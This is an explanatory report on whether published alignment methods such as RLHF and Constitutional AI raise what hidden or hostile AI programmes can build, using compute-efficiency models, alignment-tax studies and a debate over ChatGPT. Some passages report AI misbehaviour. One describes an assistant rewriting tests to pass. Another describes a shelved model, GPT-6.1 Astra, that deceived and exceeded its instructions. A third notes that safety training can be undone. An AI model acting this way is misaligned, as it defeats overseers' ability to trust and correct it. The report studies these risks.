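# Does alignment research raise what misaligned or hostile AI systems can do? How methods spread from public research to hidden programmes

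## The question and the terms it needs

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It is part of AI safety, which also includes monitoring AI systems, making them robust and preventing their misuse. Researchers at companies and universities publish much of this work openly, often with code. A method that makes a system do what people want may also make it more useful in general, and once the method is published, its inventors cannot choose who reads about it.

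The worry is that a published alignment method could make an AI system more capable when nobody outside the programme building it oversees it. In December 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes how to train an assistant to be harmless using a short written list of principles, without human labels marking which answers are harmful. Some of the paper's stated motives concern oversight, such as using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. Another is speed, because developers who change their aims no longer have to collect new labels. A second developer might adopt the method because it is cheap. Engineers might also read the paper and apply the method in a hidden programme, which is an AI development effort whose owners conceal its existence, or how capable its systems are, from the public or from inspectors. Their system could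 then become more capable without any outside oversight.

The publication is the only documented step in this chain, and the later steps are hypothetical. How much they would matter depends on facts that are hard to establish, above all whether the programme's engineers would have found something similar without the paper.

### How a language model is made

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts and considerable skill at programming and reasoning. Pretraining takes weeks or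 months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model, called a base model, is good at continuing text but unreliable as an assistant. For example, it may respond to a question by writing several more questions.

Further training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good answers, then have it write its own and reward the better ones. The judging can be done by people, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, by another model following written principles, as in *Constitutional AI*, or by an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it works. Many alignment methods belong to this later stage. It has usually needed much less computing power than pretraining, so a developer with modest means can apply such a method to a base model that somebody else pretrained.

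Training compute is the number of calculations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a sense of the range: about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and more than 10<sup>25</sup> for OpenAI's GPT-4. Compute efficiency is the capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute, and it rises with better methods and better data. Pilz and his co-authors use the words a little differently. They call this quantity "algorithmic efficiency" and keep "compute efficiency" for what a dollar buys, which they write as

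*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

Here *i* is the money spent on training compute, *f*<sub>h</sub> converts money into calculations at the current price of hardware, and *f*<sub>a</sub> converts calculations into the performance *p* of the finished model. A published training method changes *f*<sub>a</sub> for everyone who can read and apply it, but does not change *f*<sub>h</sub>. A programme that is short of chips remains short of them but gets more performance from each one.

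According to Pilz and colleagues, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together with cheaper hardware, they cut the cost of reaching that accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Such progress has what Pilz and colleagues call an access effect, which brings a fixed level of performance within reach of more actors. It also has a performance effect, which gives all developers, including the richest, a better model for the same budget. A shared method can therefore improve the followers' models without closing the gap to the leaders. The gap does close on tasks with a maximum score, because a leader who already recognises nearly every handwritten digit, for example, can barely improve.

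An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes this from open source, where the developer also releases the training data and code. Full release is rare, and none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Someone who downloads such a model can therefore alter it but does not have full instructions for making the next one.

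Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights became public on 4 November 2026, is a current example. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a common index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 64 days before Kimi's weights became public. This interval is a lag, the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model, and 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 matched its score. Both figures refer to the public frontier, the most capable systems that developers have released. The frontier proper includes unreleased systems, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

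### Misaligned systems and hostile actors

A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. For example, a company that means no harm might reward a programming assistant whenever its code passes a set of tests, and end up with an assistant that rewrites the tests. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, list this kind of fault as "proxy misspecification", in which the reward stands in for what the developer wants and a strong system exploits the difference between the two.

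A hostile actor is a state, group or person who wants to use AI to cause harm. The AI system itself may obey that actor perfectly. Criminals who use AI tools to break into computer networks are the clearest example. Underground marketplaces now sell such tools ready-made, which lowers the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on an international scientific assessment.

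The same safety research can have opposite effects in the two cases. A technique that makes models follow their developers' intentions more closely reduces misalignment, but it also gives a hostile actor a more dependable tool. For example, a hostile programme can copy the procedure for training a model from a written list of principles and write a different list. Work on teaching models to refuse harmful requests offers such a programme much less, since it can leave that step out. But a hidden programme with hostile owners may also accidentally build a misaligned system that even its owners cannot control, and alignment methods borrowed from the open literature might then protect everybody.

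### Three readings of "lower bound"

This report examines the claim that public safety research sets a floor under what misaligned or hostile AI systems can do. A floor here is the minimum capability that one can assume an actor or system will reach. The claim can mean three different things, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

The floor can be a claim about what is possible at all. If one system has performed a task, then AI systems can perform that task, and later secrecy doesn't change that. The evidence for this kind of floor is logical argument and public demonstrations. It is very firm, but it shows little about what any particular actor can do. The existence of GPT-4, for example, does not show that a group with a few hundred chips could have made it. Safety research cannot raise this floor, because it changes what people know to be possible and the resources they need to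 achieve it, not what is possible.

A claim about what a given actor can build is harder to establish. The answer depends on the actor's chips, money, data and staff, and on what it can copy. The evidence comes from measured lags between developers, records of leaks and lawsuits, data on where researchers work, the history of secret programmes in other fields, and estimates of what a hidden AI project could manage. An actor with enough hardware can download an open-weight model, so these models set a minimum for what it can have. Whether it could train a better one is a separate question.

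The most contested reading of the question is how much of this capability is due to safety research. Answering it requires a comparison with a world in which the research never took place. The natural measure is the counterfactual speed-up, which is how much earlier a capability arrives than it would have without a given piece of research. Relevant evidence includes case histories of particular methods, statistical studies of whether safety and capability rise together, and signs that other people were close to the same discovery.

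A rough calculation using the nine-month halving time from image recognition shows why the last kind of evidence matters so much. A safety team might find a method that halves the compute a capability requires. If nobody else would ever have found it, an actor with a fixed budget gets the capability about nine months sooner. If a rival laboratory would have published the same method two months later, the actor gains two months at most, even though the method is equally powerful.

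The readings can also diverge in the other direction. A state could have a high floor because it has stolen or downloaded a model, even though safety research contributed little to that model's abilities. Alternatively, the downloaded model may owe much of its usefulness to training on human feedback, in which case safety research made a real contribution that is hidden in the model's weights.

### What can travel

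Capability moves between developers in several forms, and each form leaves the recipient with different work to do.

| What travels | What it consists of | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | A description of a method, or the bare news that something works | Engineers, code, data and chips |
| Code | Programs for training, testing or running models | Data, chips and people who understand the code |
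| Weights | The trained parameters of a finished model | Hardware to run it |
| Outputs | A model's answers, which can serve for distillation: training one model on the outputs of another | A model to train, and access to the stronger one |
| Data | Training texts, human judgements of answers, test problems | Training code and chips |
| People | Experience, including tacit knowledge: know-how that is learned by practice and is hard to write down | Chips, data and colleagues |

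A safety paper contains ideas, and sometimes code and data, but not normally the weights of a leading model. Any capability a thief gains by stealing weights should therefore not be attributed to safety research. Safety papers may matter more, though, when companies disclose less about their other work. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If companies withhold their ordinary methods while their safety teams keep publishing, safety papers make up a larger share of what outsiders can learn about leading systems.

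### Where the concern comes from

Worry about the order in which technologies arrive is older than large language models. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but people can influence its pace and perhaps its place in the sequence. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. Defences should come before the attacks they are meant to stop, such as vaccines before biological weapons, because a technology that many parties share is extremely hard to contain. Bostrom argued for getting superintelligence early, because its risks will have to be faced at some point anyway and it could help reduce other risks. Sandbrink, Hobbs and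 colleagues later developed the principle for governments and research funders in *Differential technology development*, and named AI as one of the fields where it looks most promising.

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Several of the essay's categories fit AI research well. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a pathogen, can be dangerous. A general idea can be enough for a capable reader to cause harm, and sometimes just showing that something works prompts others to replicate it. Drawing attention to the most potent part of material that is already public can do further harm, because it saves an adversary from having to search for it.

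Bostrom's nearest parallel to the present question is military research. A country develops a weapon, its enemy learns of it through spies or leaks and copies it, and in the next war "we battle our own inventions". Bostrom adds that secrets may leak faster when a country's lead is bigger. If a country cannot keep secrets for more than about one generation of weapons, inventing new generations more quickly brings no lasting advantage and only hurries both sides towards more destructive arms. Bostrom does not conclude that secrecy is best. He accepts that the right response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of knowledge are so large, and he reports Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that openness leads to better results even when judged only by military strength.

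The debate became explicit in machine learning in 2022, when Hendrycks and Mazeika named the side effect. They describe a researcher who starts from model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. The researcher could reach that score with model B, which has the same general capability as A, or with model C, which is also more capable in general. Model C's extra gain is a capability externality (they write "capabilities externalities"). One of their examples is training models on what users prefer, since users prefer smarter models. They ask safety researchers to measure both safety and general capability, and to favour work that improves the balance between them.

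That advice is in tension with another aim of the field. Safety researchers try to lower the alignment tax, which is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system aligned. They do this because careless developers will not adopt a precaution that requires them to give up much. The tax can be negative, when alignment improves performance. Developers need no persuasion to adopt a method with a negative tax, and hidden programmes have the same reason to use it.

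Hendrycks and Mazeika also answer colleagues who say that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study the risks of stronger systems. They reply that advancing capabilities is "obviously not neglected", so safety researchers can leave it to the rest of the field and study the results. The reply is strong, but its premise also implies that much of what a safety paper reveals may be something the rest of the field would soon have found anyway.

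## What follows from logic alone

Part of the claim about a floor needs no evidence. Suppose an aligned AI system can find security flaws in software, and its owners use it to repair their own programs. It reads the code, guesses where the code might fail and runs a test. A criminal could use the same steps to break in. The general argument has four premises:

1. An aligned system performs a task by some mechanism.
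2. The mechanism works whether or not the system that uses it is aligned.
3. A given actor can obtain the mechanism.
4. The actor can afford to run it.

If all four premises are true, the actor can have a system that does the task about as well as the aligned one, whatever the actor wants it for. Nobody disputes the premise that a system that performs a task must do so somehow. The other three depend on facts about AI systems and the actor.

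### The inequality and its limits

Let *S* be the set of all AI systems that anyone could build, *A* the aligned systems among them, and *c*(*s*) the score of a system *s* on some task. Every member of *A* is also a member of *S*, so

max<sub>*s* ∈ *S*</sub> *c*(*s*) ≥ max<sub>*s* ∈ *A*</sub> *c*(*s*)

The best result among all systems is at least as good as the best result among the aligned ones, because "all systems" includes the aligned ones. No experiment could overturn this. Similarly, the tallest pupil in a school is at least as tall as the tallest pupil in any one class.

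However, the inequality can hold even when misaligned systems are far behind, because the best system of all may be aligned. If the best aligned system scores 80 and the best misaligned system scores 60, both sides equal 80. Any conclusion about misaligned systems also requires the assumption that the mechanism does not depend on alignment. Then *S* also contains a system with other goals that scores 80.

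The inequality also doesn't specify who builds the systems or when. Applying it to a particular hidden programme means replacing *S* with the much smaller set of systems that the programme can build by a certain time, given its chips, staff and knowledge. The best aligned system may lie outside that set, in which case the inequality implies nothing about the programme. Logic therefore settles only what is possible at all. Whether safety research enlarges the set of systems that a particular programme can build is an empirical question.

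### Whether capability depends on alignment

One way to test whether a mechanism works without alignment is to measure the alignment tax, which is the performance a model loses when it is aligned. If the tax is positive, an actor who skips alignment loses no capability and may gain some. If the tax is negative, alignment improves performance, so an actor who skips it gets a worse model.

An alignment tax is the performance lost by aligning an AI system. According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. The entry *alignment tax* on the forum LessWrong describes two extremes. With "No Tax", an aligned system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With "Max Tax", it loses all of its performance. This scale leaves out the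 possibility that alignment improves performance.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, separated three drawbacks of aligning a model in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned version, which Leike suggests measuring by the extra computation needed to make up the loss. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, the tax is 100%. A development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it started from. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3, and later about three, because it could reuse data and code.

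Only the performance tax is relevant to whether a mechanism needs alignment to work. A hidden programme can save all the money and time that alignment takes by skipping it, or some of both by copying a published method.

Measurements of the performance tax disagree widely. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. When the refusals followed a short, fixed thought, the share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science also fell, from 63.4% to 32.5%. The ordinary model underlying s1.1-32B had scored 40.8%, so about ten minutes of safety training on eight chips removed the entire gain from reasoning training. Training on refusals that followed a long chain of reasoning reduced accuracy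 less, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

More careful training can avoid most of the loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on reasoning as

*T* = max(0, *J*(*θ*<sub>0</sub>) − *J*(*θ*))

where *θ*<sub>0</sub> stands for the model's parameters before safety training, *θ* for its parameters afterwards, and *J* for its average score on harmless reasoning problems. By this definition the tax is never negative, so a gain has to be read from the scores themselves.

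Their method works on gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training step changes the parameters to improve some objective. Sun and colleagues compute one gradient for safety, *g*<sub>s</sub>, and another for reasoning, *g*<sub>r</sub>. When the two conflict, they replace the safety gradient with

*g*<sub>s</sub> − (min(0, *g*<sub>s</sub> · *g*<sub>r</sub>) / ‖*g*<sub>r</sub>‖²) *g*<sub>r</sub>

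The dot product *g*<sub>s</sub> · *g*<sub>r</sub> is negative when a step towards safety would harm reasoning. In that case the formula removes the harmful part, leaving a gradient at right angles to the reasoning gradient. When the two gradients agree, the minimum is zero and the safety gradient is unchanged. This protects reasoning only approximately, because it relies on each step being small.

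The table sets the two studies side by side. They used different tests, so only the changes are comparable.

| Study | Model | General score before | General score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, short refusals | 63.40 | 32.49 | −30.91 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, refusals with long reasoning | 63.40 | 56.31 | −7.09 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | 45.94 | 47.39 | +1.45 |
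| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 65.50 | 64.82 | −0.68 |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | 73.35 | 73.84 | +0.49 |
| Sun and colleagues | 671 billion parameters (one knowledge test) | 86.63 | 85.29 | −1.34 |

The tax in the later study is close to zero, and safety improved a great deal, with the 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rising from 44.0 to 92.8. The small gains in capability are poor evidence for a negative tax, because Sun and colleagues trained the models on mathematics and coding problems at the same time, which gave them practice in general skills. One of the tests, a mathematics examination, also has only 30 questions, and the smallest model improved on it by a single correct answer. The averages also include some losses, such as the 7-billion-parameter model's fall from 39.8 to 33.7 on one coding test.

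The size of the tax therefore seems to depend heavily on how developers train for safety. Researchers have tried for years to lower it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of the alignment tax to 2021 and lists several remedies, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes another, adding artificial texts to the pretraining data, which has only a marginal effect on general capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations and safety measures fail, also treats a loss of usefulness as something to measure in each case rather than as unavoidable.

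If the alignment tax is near zero, a model performs about equally well with and without safety training. Its capability therefore does not come from that training, and an unaligned version would be about as capable.

### When alignment makes a system more useful

The strongest evidence for a negative tax comes from training models to follow instructions. In human evaluations that Leike cites, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, even though GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Leike's explanation is that pretrained models are hard to use "because they aren't trying to help you".

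Preferring one model's answers does not prove that it knows more. GPT-3 may have had abilities that its users could not easily draw out. But such abilities have little value to someone who wants work done, so the training produced a real gain. Leike also notes that this comparison does not account for content restrictions, which may also make a model less useful when it refuses legitimate requests.

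Developers often train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Suppose instruction training raises a model's usefulness from 50 to 80, and refusal training then lowers it to 78. Together they have a negative alignment tax, because they raise usefulness by 28 points. But a hostile actor who uses only the instruction training gets 80. An overall improvement from alignment training therefore gives no protection against an actor who can choose which parts to use.

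People who did not train the model can also make this choice. Studies cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* have found that someone with a model's weights can often undo its safety training.

It is less certain how cleanly the parts separate for alignment in a broader sense. *EvalSafetyGap* covers studies that found specific components associated with refusal in some model families. These findings suggest that some refusal behaviour is modular, meaning that the parts responsible for it can change while the rest of the model stays the same, but they do not show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top. Honesty about completed work, for example, may be tied more closely to how a model plans and carries out a task.

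A recent case illustrates both sides of the issue. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Yet the model was not weak. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people had expected a major improvement over its predecessor, especially on tasks without human help.

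Judging by GPT-6.1 Astra, developers can build a highly capable system without aligning it well, which supports the premise that capability does not depend on alignment. But OpenAI could not sell that model, and a hostile actor would also struggle to use a system that deceives its owner and exceeds its orders. Such an actor needs enough alignment to make the system obey it, and has to develop or copy the methods for this. A misaligned system that pursues its own goals does not need to be useful to anyone, so its owners' difficulty in using it is weak evidence about what it could achieve for itself.

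Tests on present models may also be a poor guide to more powerful ones. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, argues that the "safety tax", the investment needed to stay safe, changes as AI advances. It would be low for systems about as capable as humans, because they have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. It would probably peak with mild to moderate superintelligence (somewhat beyond human ability). At that stage AI may automate capabilities research faster than safety research, partly because capabilities progress is easier to measure. The tax would later fall again, as researchers learn to build systems that think safely by design.

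Cotton-Barratt expresses limited confidence in this picture, which rests on reasoning rather than data. If it is right, a hidden programme that neglects safety would save the most effort at the stage when neglect is most dangerous, including to the programme itself.

### Who can obtain a capability, and when

The remaining premises concern the actor, who has to obtain the mechanism and pay for it. In the model of Pilz, Heim and Brown, performance depends on money, hardware prices and the efficiency of algorithms. The model shows how obtaining the mechanism and paying for it both become easier with time.

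Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of developer: large investors in computing power, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small groups. A model gains a new ability, "Capability X", once its performance passes a threshold that nobody can reach at first. Then algorithms and hardware improve, and everyone can get a better model for the same money, which is the performance effect. The large investors were closest to the threshold, so they cross it first. After further improvements the companies with moderate budgets can afford Capability X, and eventually individuals can too. This spread is the access effect. By then the large investors have better models.

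The idea comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied it to data instead of computing power. Let *f*(*d*) be the performance a developer gets from a quantity of data *d*, and assume that more data always improves performance. A more efficient method makes *d* as useful as a larger quantity *g*(*d*), so performance becomes *f*(*g*(*d*)). The developer can now do better with the same data, or equally well with less.

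Efficiency gains of this kind leave the order of developers unchanged. If one developer has more data than another, and both use the same method, then *f*(*g*(*d*<sub>1</sub>)) is still greater than *f*(*g*(*d*<sub>2</sub>)). The same holds for computing power. A hidden programme therefore cannot overtake a developer with more data and computing power just by reading the same papers.

This result depends on assumptions that Pilz and colleagues later relax. Their basic model keeps each developer's spending constant, but AI companies raised their investment in computing power thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. Most of the increase came from the largest companies, which widens the gap. The model also gives everyone the same methods, whereas leading companies keep many of theirs secret, which widens the gap further. A hidden programme can gain an advantage of its own, because it can use everything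 that others publish while publishing nothing itself.

The last assumption is that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. The slow spread described by the access effect does not limit an actor who downloads or steals a finished model and pays only to run it.

The rule that large investors come first also has exceptions, because some specialised systems need little computing power. The protein model AlphaFold needed about a thousand times less than GPT-3, which appeared in the same year. Pilz and colleagues think that similar tools could help develop biological weapons. A small group might gain such a dangerous ability without waiting for general models to become cheap.

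Wider access also helps defenders, so it does not translate directly into more harm. Tucker and colleagues give the example of software that finds security flaws, which helps attackers but also lets developers fix the flaws before release. Large investors may have an advantage in defence because they have better models. Pilz and colleagues warn that better models may not be enough for defence in biology, where even a very capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design.

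### A worked example

To illustrate the size of these effects, suppose a hypothetical hidden programme has one thirtieth of the leader's computing power and trains its own models. Its hardware stays the same, but it can use every new method immediately. Assume also that better methods triple compute efficiency every year, so the same hardware can do three times as much work a year later.

To match the leader's present level, the programme needs a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. The time this takes is

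*t* = ln 30 / ln 3 ≈ 3.1 years

Now suppose safety researchers publish a method that makes training 1.3 times as efficient, on top of the usual progress. The programme then needs a gain of only 30/1.3, or about 23 times, from other sources. The method saves

Δ*t* = ln 1.3 / ln 3 ≈ 0.24 years

which is about 2.9 months. The saving does not depend on how far behind the programme is. A programme with one three-thousandth of the leader's computing power would need about 7.3 years instead of 3.1, but the method would still save it 2.9 months.

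The pace of other progress does matter. Pilz and colleagues report a halving time of nine months for image recognition, which is an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to reach the leader's present level | Time saved by the method |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3.7 years | 3.4 months |
| 3 times | 3.1 years | 2.9 months |
| 10 times | 1.5 years | 1.4 months |

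When the field moves faster, the programme catches up with any fixed level sooner, and a single method contributes less time.

The leader can also use the published method, which makes its own models 1.3 times as efficient to train, so the ratio between the two remains 30 to 1. The programme reaches the leader's present level 2.9 months earlier, but it is no closer to the leader. If the leader also doubles its computing power every year while the programme's stays constant, the ratio will have grown to about 217 to 1 by the time the programme reaches the leader's starting level. The earlier date matters more for an ability that is harmful at a fixed level, such as helping to make a known pathogen, while the gap matters more in a contest where each side tries to outdo the other.

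Finally, suppose other researchers would have found the same method six months later. The programme then has an advantage for only those six months. Capability levels that it would otherwise have reached in five months, for example, arrive 2.9 months early. Levels that it would have reached more than about nine months from now arrive no earlier, because by then it would have had the method anyway. These include the leader's present level, which is still almost three years away. The method has a lasting effect only if the programme does something irreversible in the first months or uses the better model to speed up its own research.

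If safety researchers published a steady flow of such methods, one every six months and each six months before anyone else would have found it, the programme would always have one more method than it would have had without their work. The advantage from each method would still be temporary, but together the methods would keep the programme about 2.9 months ahead of where it would otherwise be for as long as the flow continued.

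## Safety methods that made AI more capable

The efficiency gains in that example were hypothetical. One can trace the effects of real safety methods by following each method from the paper that introduced it to the products that used it. Researchers usually state their motives, later researchers cite the original paper, and some developers disclose which methods they adopted.

People write case histories only after somebody has noticed a link between a safety paper and a later gain in capability. Safety papers that led to no such gain are rarely written up, so a collection of cases makes the effect look more common than it is. Companies can also borrow ideas from safety papers without saying so, and missing those cases biases the collection in the other direction. Cases can show that safety research has sometimes raised capability, and by what route, but not how often. A citation is weak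 evidence by itself, because the later work may never have reached a leading AI system.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. This works well when a program can calculate the reward, as with the score in a video game. It works badly for a task such as cleaning a table, because nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot only for cleaning the table in the way people want.

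In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues proposed learning the reward from people. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and several co-authors worked at DeepMind. They linked badly specified rewards to recent concerns about misalignment, and wrote that communicating people's actual objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns. In the introduction, they also wrote that they wanted reinforcement learning to handle many more tasks, so the method was meant from the start to make AI more capable as well as safer.

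It has three steps, which run at the same time:

1. **Comparisons.** A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. Each choice takes about three to five seconds.
2. **Reward model.** A neural network learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of behaviour a reward.
3. **Policy training.** The system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, changes to earn more of the predicted reward.

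The reward model treats each choice as partly random. If *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the probability that a person prefers clip A is

*P*(A preferred to B) = e<sup>*R*<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*R*<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>*R*<sub>B</sub></sup>)

The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when they differ by one point. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Chess ratings use the same idea, with game results in place of comparisons.

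People had to judge less than 1% of the system's behaviour, because the reward model scored the rest. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time, although it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for a backflip by hand. On some tasks, training on human judgements produced better results than training on the true score, possibly because people rewarded partial progress that the true score did not count.

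Christiano has since explained that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was meant as a first step. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also depend on learning from costly human judgements, and many researchers thought such training was impractical. A 2017 attempt to apply RLHF to language models did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team at OpenAI finished its first such project in 2019.

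### What RLHF did for GPT-3

The method's commercial value became clear with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT as a project of OpenAI's alignment team. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, a step called supervised training. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of many other prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons, which saves the contractors time. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these rankings.

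In the last step, the language model wrote its own answers and changed its parameters to raise

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*))

Here *r* is the predicted reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, *π* is the probability that the model gives this answer, and *π*<sub>0</sub> is the same probability before this step. The second term penalises drift from the supervised model. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, for example, the penalty is about 2.3*β*. Without this term, the model might learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates.

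In the best-known result, which Jan Leike cited as evidence of a negative alignment tax, people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples narrowed the gap, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time.

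The improvement also took little computing. RLHF used 60 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, while pretraining GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about sixty times as much. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that alignment training was a better investment than larger models, at least for the tasks their customers cared about. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early response to their paper, recommended such training even to readers interested purely in capabilities.

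These comparisons measure how useful an answer seemed to the contractors, who did not write most of the prompts. Many prompts came from users of earlier versions of InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, although prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results. RLHF initially made the model worse on several standard tests of reading and translation. Mixing in some of the original pretraining reduced these losses and raised one score above GPT-3's, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

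RLHF also made InstructGPT more useful than GPT-3 to a hostile actor. During training the contractors put helpfulness first, and the model usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. When told to produce toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did. Nielsen (2025) argues more generally in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger of very advanced AI is the power it gives people, so alignment work can bring catastrophic capabilities closer even if no system escapes control.

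Frontier AI developers adopted RLHF. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and Meta collected over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat the following year. Developers have since changed parts of the method, and many now use direct preference optimisation, which fits a model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

In early 2023, Christiano publicly defended the decision to work on RLHF. He argued that the method had so far contributed little to the business value of language models, because training them to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, other people would have been increasingly certain to develop it. He guessed that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

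Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had just become a sensation. He estimated that ChatGPT had affected AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had also improved the underlying model since GPT-3. He thought that the free and convenient chat interface mattered more than RLHF, and that GPT-4's release, if nothing earlier, would have shown the public how good language models had become.

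| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment because of ChatGPT | About $10 billion | Sceptical at first, but probably willing to accept this as 2–5% of a very broad total |
| ChatGPT with supervised training only | A much less successful product | A very similar effect |
| How much sooner advanced AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |

Habryka defended the $10 billion figure with a rough calculation. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, guessed that it could vary by about half from year to year, and attributed half of that variation to successful products. That came to $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to account for 8–20% of it to reach $10 billion. Another participant doubted the total. To invest $50 billion, a single large company would have to hire about 55,000 people at plausible salaries and equipment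 costs, which seemed to this participant too many to add in a year.

Christiano also corrected the statistics, in Habryka's favour. When causes of variation are independent, the squares of their sizes add up to the square of the total variation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for a hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each, because 100 × 10² = 100². An effect of $10 billion is therefore less remarkable than it appears.

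The two ended up closer than their opening statements suggested. Habryka's estimate was higher mostly because he assumed that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go towards the most advanced AI and so speed it up three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. If RLHF deserves half the credit, his range implies a counterfactual speed-up of four to eight weeks. Christiano's view implies a small fraction of one to four weeks. These figures are all informed guesses, and nobody derived them from a model that could be checked against data.

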